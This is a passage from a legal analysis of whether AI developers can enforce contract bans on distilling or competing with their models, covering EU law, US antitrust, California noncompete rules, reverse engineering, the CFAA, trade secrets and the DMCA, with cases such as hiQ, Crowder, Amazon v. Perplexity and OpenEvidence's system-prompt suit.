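The EU Court of Justice reached almost the opposite result from Alsup in *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015). PR Aviation ran a website that compared the prices of low-cost flights and took a commission on bookings. It collected flight data from Ryanair's website, where visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that banned automated extraction for commercial purposes without a licence. Ryanair sued in the Netherlands, and the Dutch Supreme Court asked the EU court whether European law allowed this restriction.

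The EU's database directive gives lawful users of a protected database certain rights, such as extracting insubstantial parts of it, and cancels contract terms that take those rights away. PR Aviation wanted to rely on these rules, but the case reached the EU court on the assumption that neither copyright nor the separate database right protected Ryanair's data. The court held that the directive therefore did not apply, so it did not stop Ryanair from restricting use by contract, though national law could still impose limits.

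Oddly, this means that a database owner can contract around the users' rights in the directive only if the database is unprotected. In *Ryanair*, the absence of protection was the reason that the directive's limits did not apply to the contract. In the United States, it is a reason to override the contract, because it suggests that Congress wanted the material to be free.

A competing-use ban on unprotected outputs may therefore be safer from this kind of challenge in Europe than in New York, though national rules on unfair contract terms or competition law could still defeat it. The lack of copyright may also strengthen such a ban under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which overrides contract terms that stop research organisations from mining protected works they can lawfully access. A university might be able to mine ChatGPT's answers for research despite OpenAI's ban if those answers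 had copyright, but otherwise it can't rely on this exception and may have to comply with the ban.

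## Competition law and the right to reverse engineer

Even if copyright law does not preempt a competing-use ban, the ban can still violate competition law (antitrust in the US), which restricts agreements and conduct that shield a company from rivals other than by offering a better or cheaper product. A clause that forbids customers to build competing products is an obvious target, but US courts largely let companies choose whom they deal with, and a challenger needs evidence about the whole market as well as the clause.

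### Refusing to sell and selling on a condition

In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2020), Judge Edward Chen of the Northern District of California dismissed hiQ's antitrust claims against LinkedIn. hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles and used them to tell employers which of their staff other companies were likely to recruit. LinkedIn blocked hiQ's access in 2017 after developing what hiQ described as a competing service. Chen began from the general rule that businesses may choose whom they deal with and on what terms, even when the other party is a rival.

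The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three ski mountains had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of a fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell tickets to its rival, even at the retail price. Under Ninth Circuit law, a challenger must now show that the company ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement, that its only conceivable purpose was to give up short-term profit to exclude competition, and that it already sells the same product to similar customers. hiQ could not show that it had any such arrangement with LinkedIn. LinkedIn employees had attended hiQ's conferences, and one had accepted an award there, but Chen did not regard that as doing business together. LinkedIn (2020) noted in a later filing that hiQ chose not to amend the dismissed claims.

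Selling on the condition that the buyer not compete is riskier for the seller than refusing to sell. Henderson and Lemley consider it "significantly more problematic." Suppose a flour mill refuses to supply a baker who plans to open a mill. The baker loses a supplier but can still open the mill. If the only mill in the county sells to every baker who promises never to open one, it prevents the people best placed to compete with it from doing so.

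In *Todd Crowder, et al. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2024), Judge Haywood Gilliam of the same district court let a claim of this kind proceed. The plaintiffs, who subscribe to LinkedIn's premium service, allege that LinkedIn gave selected software developers private user data through an API only if they promised not to compete with it, and that subscription prices stayed high because nobody entered the market. LinkedIn has described the agreements as "inclusionary, not exclusionary", presumably because the developers receive data they would otherwise lack.

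The plaintiffs' main evidence for the promise was a 2019 blog post by someone who, according to LinkedIn, had never seen an agreement. Gilliam accepted the allegation for the motion, as judges must at that stage, but noted in a footnote that the agreements LinkedIn had produced so far did not seem to contain an outright promise not to compete. His decision supports the legal theory much more than it supports the plaintiffs' version of events.

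The case is still undecided. The two sides agreed to a settlement under which LinkedIn would stop using and enforcing the disputed clauses for three years, but in December 2025 Gilliam refused to approve it. According to Zelle LLP's *The Northern District Rejects Settlement Attempt on Unlawful Monopolization Claims Against LinkedIn*, he objected that subscribers would get no money while their lawyers would get $4 million. In August 2026 a judge allowed the plaintiffs to question LinkedIn executives under oath, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Allows Depositions of LinkedIn Leaders in Antitrust Case* (2026).

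A stronger precedent for AI developers is *State of New York, et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023), decided by the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. From 2013 to 2018, Facebook forbade app developers to use its free software tools to promote a product that replicated one of Facebook's core products, or to export user data to such a product. The US government, supporting the states that sued, argued that these restrictions were fundamentally different from a refusal to deal. The court disagreed and reasoned that the states wanted a dominant company to lend its facilities to potential competitors, which antitrust law rarely requires.

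Under the AI developers' bans, as under Facebook's rule, a customer may still build a rival without using the service. The *Crowder* plaintiffs, by contrast, allege a promise not to compete at all. OpenAI's ban applies only to training on outputs, so it is fairly easy to defend. Anthropic's is harder to defend because it also covers other uses of Claude to build a competing product. For a software company whose engineers write most of their code with Claude, this ban may be close in practice to a promise not to compete.

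### What a challenger would have to prove

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 2 prohibits monopolising a market or attempting to do so. Accepting a developer's terms normally creates an agreement, so a challenger could easily prove that part of a section 1 claim. It would then usually have to define a market, show that the developer has power in it, and prove that the ban harms competition there, not just the challenger's own business. Under the rule of reason, the developer can answer that the ban benefits competition, and the challenger can reply that a less restrictive term would have achieved the same benefit.

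hiQ's antitrust claim failed on market definition, before Judge Chen considered LinkedIn's conduct. hiQ claimed a market for "people analytics" but did not explain why employers couldn't get similar predictions from their own records or other public sources. A start-up that claimed a market in Claude's answers would face the same objection, since customers can also buy answers from OpenAI or Google.

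An antitrust claim would probably fail against a developer with 30 per cent of sales in a properly defined market for advanced models. The developer has no monopoly, and a claim of attempted monopolisation requires a dangerous probability that it will gain one. A start-up that dislikes its ban can buy from another supplier.

The start-up has a better argument if every leading developer uses the same ban. Henderson and Lemley's survey of 2024 terms found such bans at Google, Microsoft and Midjourney as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft's ban was the broadest. It forbade customers to use data from its AI services to train "any other AI service", whether or not that service competed with Microsoft.

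If the developers had agreed to adopt these bans, the start-up would have a strong section 1 claim. But similar clauses don't prove an agreement. Each developer has its own reason to want a ban, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court refused to infer a conspiracy from parallel conduct alone.

The start-up could instead challenge each developer's agreements with customers and ask the court to consider their combined effect. In *Standard Stations* (1949), the Supreme Court condemned an oil company's exclusive contracts with petrol stations even though they covered only about 7 per cent of regional sales. It did so partly because the company's main competitors used similar contracts. The case is of limited help to the start-up because the court applied a statute that covers goods but not services, and later courts have generally demanded more evidence of harm.

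Harm to competition is hard to prove while new competitors keep appearing and some open-weight developers allow training on their models' outputs. But Anthropic has itself complained that rivals save time by distilling, which implies that a ban everyone obeyed would slow new competitors down and gives a challenger some evidence of harm.

A rival might also raise antitrust law as a defence when a developer sues it for breach. The Supreme Court has kept this defence narrow. In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), it made a buyer pay for onions although the sale was allegedly part of a scheme to restrict supply. But it left room for the defence where a judgment would itself enforce the unlawful conduct. An order to stop building a competing model would do so if the contract's ban on competing models were unlawful.

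### The developers' case for the bans

Developers can argue that competing-use bans let them sell good models to almost everyone. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model, and a rival can reproduce most of the model's abilities by buying $5 million worth of its answers. The rival can charge much less because it has so little to recover. If the law guaranteed rivals this option, investors would prefer to wait for someone else to train the next model, and there would be fewer good models to use or distil.

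US courts take this kind of argument seriously. In *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977), the Supreme Court held that the rule of reason applied to a television maker's limits on where its dealers could sell. One justification it recognised for such limits was that, without them, dealers who pay for advertising and repairs may lose sales to dealers who don't.

Developers would not necessarily sell on more generous terms if courts struck down the bans. They could keep their best models for internal use, sell only to companies they had vetted, reveal less in each answer, or charge every customer more to cover the risk of copying. All of these would hurt customers with no interest in training a model, such as a hospital or a small shop. A ban does not affect such customers and only requires prospective rivals to do their own training. Those rivals can still hire researchers, collect data,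 read published work and sell a better model.

Customers also know the rule before they build anything. The *Amicus Brief in the Matter of State of New York et al* (2022), which the technology policy think tank ITIF filed in support of Facebook, described Facebook's restriction as "forward-looking". A company that accepts Anthropic's terms today can't complain that Anthropic attracted it with one set of terms and then changed them.

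Developers can also argue from safety. A developer may spend months testing a model and training it to refuse to help with biological weapons. If models distilled from it lack those refusals, a developer required to sell answers for distillation would be helping to undo its own precautions.

These arguments are good reasons for some ban, but they don't justify all of the current restrictions. Free riding explains a ban on training with outputs, but not why a customer may not use Claude to fix bugs in a competing product that wasn't trained on Claude's outputs. Nor does it explain why the bans have no time limit, since a model's answers become less valuable to rivals as better models appear. Developers trained their own models on other people's writing, which makes them unsympathetic when they complain of free riding but doesn't refute the economic argument.

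Courts may also resist the safety argument. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the claim that a ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings, because antitrust law doesn't let companies argue that competition is unsafe. A developer would do better to argue that its safeguards are part of what makes its product good. It would also have a stronger case if its terms allowed distillation by companies that kept equivalent safeguards, since the present bans apply to careful and reckless competitors alike.

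### California's section 16600

In their standard US terms, OpenAI and Anthropic choose California law, which places unusually strict limits on promises not to compete. With a few exceptions, section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts to the extent that they restrain anyone "from engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business".

California's ban on noncompete agreements is close to absolute for employees. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce an accountant's promise not to serve certain clients for a limited time after leaving the firm. The firm argued that he could still practise accounting for everyone else, but the court declined to make an exception for narrow restraints.

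The court treats restraints between businesses differently. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), a drug company had agreed to help Ixchel develop a treatment, then dropped the work under a settlement with Biogen. Ixchel argued that section 16600 automatically voided the company's promise to Biogen to stop the work. The court held that judges should apply a rule of reason to restraints on business dealings, asking whether they promote or suppress competition. Otherwise, the statute might void ordinary arrangements such as exclusive supply contracts.

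A business that challenges a competing-use ban under section 16600 needs much the same market evidence as it would under federal law, though it doesn't have to prove that the developer is a monopolist. An individual programmer could argue that *Edwards* should apply instead, because Anthropic's consumer terms restrict how people who write software for a living can use Claude. That argument is probably weak, because *Edwards* was about people leaving a job, and the programmer can still compete using other tools.

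### Copyright misuse

A developer that relies on copyright also risks a finding of copyright misuse. Under this doctrine, courts won't enforce a copyright while its owner is using it to gain control over something the copyright doesn't cover.

Henderson and Lemley call *Lasercomb America v. Reynolds* (1990) the foundational case. Lasercomb sold software for designing the steel dies that cut cardboard for boxes, and its standard licence forbade customers to develop competing software for 99 years. A customer copied the program and sold it as its own. The Fourth Circuit refused to enforce Lasercomb's copyright because of the 99-year restriction, even though the copying was clear and the defendants hadn't signed the version of the licence that contained the restriction.

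The Fifth Circuit later applied the doctrine in *Alcatel v. DGI* (1999). A maker of telephone switching equipment licensed its software only for use with its own hardware. DGI copied the software to make sure its expansion cards would work with it. The court found misuse because the licence gave the manufacturer indirect control over cards in which it had no copyright.

The defence of copyright misuse matters little when a developer sues over outputs, because the developer probably has no copyright in them. It matters more for open-weight licences that ban competing uses, such as Stability AI's 2024 licence. If Stability sued somebody for copying the weights, the defendant could argue that the company was using whatever copyright it had in one model to suppress others. Stability could try to avoid this defence by suing only for breach of contract, since misuse is mainly a defence to infringement.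 But the contract claim would be more likely to be preempted, and Stability could bring it only against people who had accepted the licence.

### Contracts against reverse engineering

Reverse engineering usually means studying a finished product to find out how it works. US trade secret law permits it, so a company may buy a rival's lock and take it apart to learn its mechanism. But many software contracts forbid customers to reverse engineer the program, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether such bans are enforceable.

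In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), Vault sold discs that prevented people from copying the programs stored on them. Quaid studied the protection system and sold a product that defeated it. Vault relied on a licence that forbade customers to decompile or disassemble its program (convert it back into a form that programmers can read). A Louisiana statute expressly authorised such terms. The Fifth Circuit held that federal copyright law preempted that part of the statute, so Vault could not enforce the ban.

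The Federal Circuit reached the opposite result in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003). Harold Bowers sold an add-on for computer-aided design software under a licence that prohibited reverse engineering. Baystate bought it, studied it and released a competing product. The court accepted that copyright law may permit reverse engineering as fair use, but held that people can give up that freedom by contract. It upheld the jury's finding of breach.

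The majority in *Bowers* distinguished *Vault* as a ruling about a state statute, not about private agreements. Judge Timothy Dyk dissented, arguing that a buyer who negotiates a ban on reverse engineering may be bound by it, but that a seller should not be able to remove everyone's fair use rights by printing a few words on the package. AI developers whose terms apply to every customer are in much the same position as that seller.

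Henderson and Lemley see a strong policy argument against these contracts, which let a company's standard terms override a limit on trade secret protection that they consider constitutionally required. The usual reply, as with fair use, is that people must keep a promise not to do something even if the law would otherwise allow it. This is less convincing when nobody can buy the product without making the promise.

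### Whether distillation is reverse engineering

The Supreme Court described reverse engineering in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974) as "starting with the known product and working backward to divine the process" behind it. Distillation starts with a known product, since the rival buys a model's answers and studies the pattern in them. But the rival usually doesn't discover how the developer trained the model, how its parts fit together or what its weights are. It trains another model to respond similarly, much as a company could record every note of a competitor's piano and sell a digital instrument without learning how to build a piano.

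Henderson and Lemley consider it unclear what counts as reverse engineering a model. They think the term fits better when someone uses a model's answers to uncover its internal details, and cite 2024 research in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact values of part of a closed model.

If distillation counts as reverse engineering, a rival that distills a model can rely on *Vault* and on trade secret law's tolerance of reverse engineering, but it also breaches any general ban on the practice. If distillation doesn't count, a general ban may not cover it, and the developer must rely on its competing-use ban. OpenAI's business terms reduce the doubt about whether distillation counts by defining reverse engineering to include model extraction.

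*Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989) counts against the view, which a judge might hold, that distillation deserves less tolerance because it can be quick and cheap and adds little to anyone's understanding. Florida had prohibited boat builders from using a competitor's finished hull as a mould, which copies a design without requiring anyone to understand it. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it restricted the copying of designs that federal patent law left free. A developer could still answer that its contract terms bind only people who accepted them, whereas Florida's statute bound every boat builder.

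### European competition and software rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between businesses that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. Such an agreement is void unless it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than is indispensable, and leaves substantial competition in place. Developers could argue that their restrictions meet these conditions by protecting investment and safety, but a ban that covers more than training on outputs might not be indispensable. Article 101 wouldn't help a student who uses ChatGPT as a hobby, because the student isn't a business.

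EU rules give many agreements between suppliers and their customers a safe harbour if neither side has more than 30 per cent of its market. The safe harbour generally excludes agreements between competitors, so it probably wouldn't cover an agreement with a rival laboratory, even one that is a customer. It also excludes non-compete obligations on the buyer that last indefinitely or for more than five years. Lawyers could dispute whether a ban on competing uses is such an obligation, because the customer may still compete by other means. An agreement outside the safe harbour can still be lawful, but its effects have to be examined.

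EU law deals more directly than US law with an industry where every company uses the same clause. In *Delimitis* (1991), a dispute over a German pub's promise to buy its beer from one brewery, the EU Court of Justice told national courts to consider all the similar contracts in the market together. If together they make the market hard to enter, a supplier's contracts breach Article 101 when they contribute significantly to that effect. A start-up facing the same ban from every leading model developer could make this argument without proving that the developers conspired.

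The EU's Software Directive goes further and voids contract terms that take away either of two rights. Anyone entitled to use a copy of a program may observe, study and test how it works while running it in permitted ways. They may also decompile it where this is indispensable for making another program work with it.

Whether a licence can forbid reverse engineering can depend on the jurisdiction, as *SAS Institute v. World Programming* shows. World Programming bought an inexpensive learning edition of SAS's statistics software, studied its behaviour and wrote a competing program that did the same things. In 2012 the EU Court of Justice held that copyright doesn't protect a program's functionality, and that a licence can't stop a lawful user from studying a program in this way. SAS also sued in the United States over much the same conduct, and won. In 2017 the Fourth Circuit upheld the finding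 that World Programming had breached the licence, including its ban on reverse engineering.

An API customer probably can't use the directive, however, because it protects people who have the right to use a *copy* of a program, and the model stays on the developer's servers. Someone who downloads open weights does have a copy, but a court might decide that weights are not a computer program. As in *Ryanair*, the user would then lose a protection against restrictive terms because the material falls outside the legislation.

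Competition authorities have started to examine related practices. Japan's Fair Trade Commission warned in a June 2025 report that dominant holders of computing power, data or expertise could break competition law by restricting rivals' access, though it had not found them doing so, according to Clifford Chance's *JFTC Publishes Interim Report on Generative AI, Identifying Potential Antitrust Issues* (2025). In a later note, published as OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the Japanese authority observed that developers increasingly train on synthetic data because good data from the web may run out. As developers come to depend on synthetic data, a ban on training with a leading model's outputs increasingly resembles a restriction on access to data.

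The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of online content for AI, according to DLA Piper's *Algorithm to Advantage*. One of the Commission's concerns is that YouTube's policies bar rival developers from training on its videos while Google uses them for its own models. The videos are people's work rather than a model's outputs, but the Commission will still have to consider when a dominant company may use its terms to keep training material from competitors.

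## Claims beyond breach of contract

A developer may have other claims if its competing-use ban fails in court, or if it has no contract with the company it wants to stop. Some come from federal statutes and others from tort law, which covers inducing someone else to breach a contract. None requires the developer to prove a broken promise, but the terms still matter because they help show who had permission to use the service and what people said to get it. Henderson and Lemley expect two of the main federal statutes to offer only "limited recourse".

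### Unauthorised access to computers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, creates criminal offences and also lets victims sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* sets out what the plaintiff in a case like this must prove. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a protected computer, which in practice means almost any computer on the internet. The defendant must also have lacked authorisation or gone beyond it, and obtained information as a result. The plaintiff's losses must total at least $5,000 within a year.

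In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court made the CFAA much less useful against customers. A Georgia police sergeant had broken his department's rules by using his valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to enter the database and the statute doesn't punish people for entering with a bad purpose. The Court noted that the government's reading might make it a crime for an employee to read the news on a work computer.

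A paying customer who trains a rival model on Claude's answers is in much the same position as the sergeant. The customer may have broken a promise to Anthropic but was allowed to send the questions. According to Variant, the same is probably true of a user who sells conversations to a company that distils models.

The CFAA is more useful against someone the developer has already banned. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power ran a site that brought together people's contacts from several social networks. With its users' permission, it entered their Facebook accounts and promoted itself to their friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and tried to block it, but Power got around the block. The Ninth Circuit held that Power had no authorisation after it received the letter, even though its users had given permission. The court added that breaking a website's terms of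 use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

An AI developer could do as Facebook did and close the account, tell its owner in writing not to come back, and sue if they do. This is easier with a known company than with people using invented names. If those people open a second account, the developer has to show they knew the ban applied to them and not just to the first account.

A laboratory in a country the developer doesn't serve may never have had an account that the developer could revoke. The developer's terms exclude the laboratory, but under *Power Ventures* a breach of those terms probably isn't enough for liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Van Buren* left open whether limits on access must be built into the computer system or can come from contracts and policies.

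Even a personal warning may achieve little if the service doesn't require a login. LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter much like Facebook's, but in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) the Ninth Circuit thought the letter probably didn't make hiQ's access unauthorised, because the profiles were public and nobody needed authorisation to see them. The court was deciding only whether to leave a preliminary injunction in place, but its reasoning would make it hard to use the CFAA against someone who questioned a chatbot that doesn't require an account.

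Even a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model may not meet the $5,000 requirement, because only certain losses count. They include the cost of responding to an intrusion and revenue lost because the service was interrupted, but not sales lost to a cheaper rival. If three engineers each spend 40 hours tracing a network of false accounts, at $100 an hour, the $12,000 cost would satisfy courts that accept the cost of investigating. Variant reports that other courts require harm tied to the computer systems themselves.

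Plaintiffs have proved every other element of a CFAA claim and still lost because they did not prove enough loss. In 2024 a Delaware jury found Booking.com liable under the CFAA over access to Ryanair's website, but the judge set the verdict aside early the next year because Ryanair had not proved $5,000 of qualifying loss.

California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act has no $5,000 minimum and also covers people who copy data from a computer without permission. Bloomberg Law's *Celebrity Birthday Data-Theft Claim Advances in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that a federal judge let the website Famous Birthdays sue an influencer-marketing company under this statute for allegedly bypassing technical measures to scrape its data.

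### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit limited both statutes in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon through a user's account. Amazon sent Perplexity a letter telling it to stop, and later sued. In March Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on *Power Ventures* and found strong evidence that Perplexity had continued without authorisation after the letter.

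The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August, holding that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers with the help of a tool. Comet took screenshots on the user's computer and sent them to Perplexity, whose servers sent back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's computer communicated with Amazon. Cooley explains that the judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine.

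The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges worried Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September (*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, MediaPost, 2026). The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, so Amazon can still try to prove different facts.

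The ruling could help a rival developer that collects answers through other people's accounts. For example, the rival might offer Claude users a browser plug-in that copies their conversations to the rival's servers. The plug-in runs on each user's computer, and the rival never contacts Anthropic's systems. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, only the user has accessed Claude, and the user had permission.

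A proxy business that resells access to Claude is easier to sue than the laboratory that buys its service, because the proxy's own servers send the requests to Anthropic. Anthropic would argue that the laboratory caused the access, and the laboratory would reply that it was the proxy that accessed Anthropic's systems.

Other cases could go against the plug-in's maker too. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, cites *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), in which Ticketmaster prevailed over a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much an AI company does to help its users. At some point, which nobody can yet identify, that help would make the company itself the responsible party.

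The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in contract or tort. The judges wrote in a footnote that Amazon could still use its terms of service to regulate its users' access. An AI developer could do the same, but a claim for breach of those terms would be against its own customer, not the rival that supplied the plug-in.

### Trade secrets and model outputs

Trade secret law can apply to companies that never promised the developer anything. A company that acquires a secret is liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained the secret by improper means. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the information must be valuable because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Improper means include theft, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy,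 but not reverse engineering.

A developer's terms can help prove that it took reasonable measures to protect its trade secrets. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, a guide for lawyers, reports that recent appeals court decisions under Massachusetts law depend heavily on whether the owner imposed contractual and technical limits on use and disclosure. A rule against sharing logins is one such limit, even if the developer never sues anyone for breaking it.

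The closest precedent for distillation is *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020). Compulife kept a database of life insurance premiums and let the public get individual quotes online. Its competitors hired someone who used a program to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. The trial judge found no misappropriation of trade secrets, partly because anyone could look up a quote. The Eleventh Circuit sent the case back, reasoning that using a bot to take more quotes than any person could collect by hand might be improper, even though each quote was public. In 2024 it upheld a finding that the competitors had misappropriated Compulife's secret.

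*Compulife* would help a developer show that someone who collected answers in bulk through false accounts used improper means, but it would help less in showing that the answers contain a secret. Compulife's competitors got part of the database itself, whereas a company that distils Claude gets only answers, not its weights or training methods. Anthropic would have to argue that answers collected in bulk stand in for the secrets behind them. Variant notes that no court has accepted this argument.

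The argument looks weak for ordinary distillation, because the student model has its own weights and may have a different design. It would be stronger against someone who used a model's replies to calculate its weights, as Carlini and colleagues did for part of a closed model. A paying customer could still defend this as reverse engineering. According to Variant, that defence is probably unavailable to someone who gained access without authorisation.

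It is clearer that outputs can reveal a system prompt, the standing instructions a company writes for its model, because the model may repeat it word for word. OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for medical professionals, sued three competitors in 2025 over alleged attempts to extract confidential information from its product. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence accused one of them, Pathway Medical, of impersonating a medical provider to get access.

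Pathway argued that OpenEvidence had not alleged access to any non-public information. According to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, Pathway described questioning a model through a public interface as lawful reverse engineering. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asks whether details that a model gives out freely can still be a trade secret.

OpenEvidence never obtained a final judgment on this point. It dropped the Pathway case in October 2025 after Doximity, another defendant, bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It then settled with Veracity Health, and a year later with Doximity, as Hughes (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*. A court that followed *Compulife* might protect a system prompt taken by deception, but the company would first have to show that ordinary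 users couldn't get the same text by asking.

The developer must also connect the rival itself to the misappropriation. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit in which Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take the secrets.

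Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that if the case had continued, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI actually used what was taken. Use is also hard to prove after distillation, because a student model's weights don't show whose answers it was trained on. The developer would need the rival's training records, or account logs that match a known training set.

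### Digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits both circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works and supplying tools for doing so. Congress was thinking mainly of locks on films and music, but companies now invoke it against scraping.

A claim over bypassing a technical barrier depends heavily on what the barrier protects. Google sued SerpApi for bypassing SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping automated programs away from its search results. In July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims but allowed Google to amend them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results Dismissed* (2026) explains that section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers only measures that restrict access to copyrighted works, and that Google needed to show authorisation from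 the copyright owners. Google amended its complaint, and SerpApi (2026) asked the court in August to dismiss it again.

Reddit did better with its DMCA claims in New York against SerpApi and Perplexity. Loeb & Loeb report that the judge found it plausible that some snippets of Reddit posts were creative enough for copyright. Reddit had also described agreements that required Google to protect its content. SerpApi argued that Google's SearchGuard couldn't control access to pages that any human could read. The judge disagreed and compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens for residents but not for other visitors.

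The judge also held that a plaintiff under section 1201 need not own the copyright in the material behind the lock. Somebody must still own one, however. AI developers probably don't own copyright in their models' answers, and perhaps nobody does. A developer might point to answers that reproduce other people's copyrighted work, but it would then have to show that the owners had authorised the lock, and it would be admitting that its model repeats protected text. A system prompt written by the company's staff is a better candidate for protection.

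A paying customer who logs in normally hasn't circumvented anything. A banned user who signs up again with false details may not have either, because the developer issued the new password. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a New York federal judge held that using someone else's valid password without permission was not circumvention, though other courts have disagreed. According to Variant, a banned user who evades Anthropic's blocks could violate the DMCA, but only if there is a valid copyright.

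### Trespass, fraud and unjust enrichment

Trespass to chattels is a claim for intentionally interfering with someone's personal property, such as a computer server. The developer must show that the interference was unauthorised and caused harm. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent six rounds of critical emails to thousands of Intel staff and got around the company's attempts to block them. The California Supreme Court rejected the trespass claim because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their operation. The time staff spent reading and discussing the emails did not count as harm for this claim.

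A paying customer's requests don't impair the servers either, since server capacity is what an AI developer sells. Banning the customer would make later requests unauthorised, but the developer would still have to show harm. Heavy traffic that slowed the service for other customers might be enough. Variant reports that some courts have let claims proceed where scraping programs strained a website's capacity.

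A fraud claim is better suited to false accounts. In California the plaintiff must prove that the defendant knowingly made a false statement to get the plaintiff to rely on it, and that the plaintiff reasonably did so and suffered harm. The developer can make this easier to prove by using its terms and sign-up page to require customers to state who they are. A developer that never asks who owns a company will find it harder to prove that the company lied about its ownership.

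The developer may have trouble proving that the lie caused its loss. In *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999), two television reporters used false job applications to get work in supermarkets, where they secretly filmed staff handling food. The Fourth Circuit threw out the fraud award, reasoning that Food Lion had paid the reporters because they did the work, not because of what they wrote on the applications.

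A rival that opens an account under a false name and pays the usual price could make a similar argument, because the developer received what it charged for each answer. Food Lion also failed to recover for the harm the broadcast did to its business, but partly because of free speech protections that would not help an AI company training a model. The developer's best argument is that it would have refused the rival at any price.

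A customer can also commit fraud under its own name by making a promise it never intends to keep. In *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985), the California Supreme Court allowed a claim of this kind to proceed even if the promise was unenforceable because it was not in writing. It also said that breaking a promise doesn't prove the person intended to break it from the start. A developer would want internal messages showing that the customer planned to train a rival model when it accepted the terms. Even then, a court that thought copyright law overrode the competing-use ban might be reluctant to enforce the same ban through a fraud claim.

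Unjust enrichment is a claim that the defendant unfairly kept a benefit at the plaintiff's expense. Courts generally don't allow it when a valid contract covers the matter, so it adds little against a paying customer. It could be more useful against a rival that has no contract with the developer, but copyright law may preempt it. Variant describes a case in which a court dismissed an unjust enrichment claim against Meta for copying books to train its model. Reddit's similar claim against Anthropic survived because it didn't rest on copying alone.

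### Access and later training

Variant concludes that most of these claims depend much more on how someone obtained a model's answers than on what they did with them. The table compares a customer that paid for its own account and gave true details with someone who used false details to return after a clear ban.

| Claim | Honest paying customer | Someone who returned after a ban |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Probably fails | Strong if the developer can prove $5,000 of qualifying loss |
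| Trade secrets | Weak, and reverse engineering is a defence | Improper means are easier to prove, but the outputs may reveal no secret |
| DMCA | Fails | Doubtful without a copyrighted work |
| Trespass to chattels | Fails | Fails unless the traffic impaired the servers |
| Fraud | Fails unless the customer never meant to keep its promise | Lie easy to prove, loss harder |
| Unjust enrichment | Usually unavailable because of the contract | Possible if it rests on deception |

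Variant's distinction works best for the CFAA. In trade secret and DMCA claims, a developer can prove deception and still lose because the outputs contain neither a secret nor a copyrighted work. Most of these claims therefore require improper access, but proving it is often not enough.

These claims also depend on timing. Suppose a company collects a million answers through an honest account in January, the developer bans the company in March, and the company trains a model on the answers in June. The CFAA and trespass claims probably fail, because the company was authorised when it collected the answers and has not accessed the service since. If the company had no plan to train a rival when it collected the answers, a fraud claim fails as well. The developer then has to rely mainly on the contract's competing-use restriction, the term most exposed to preemption.

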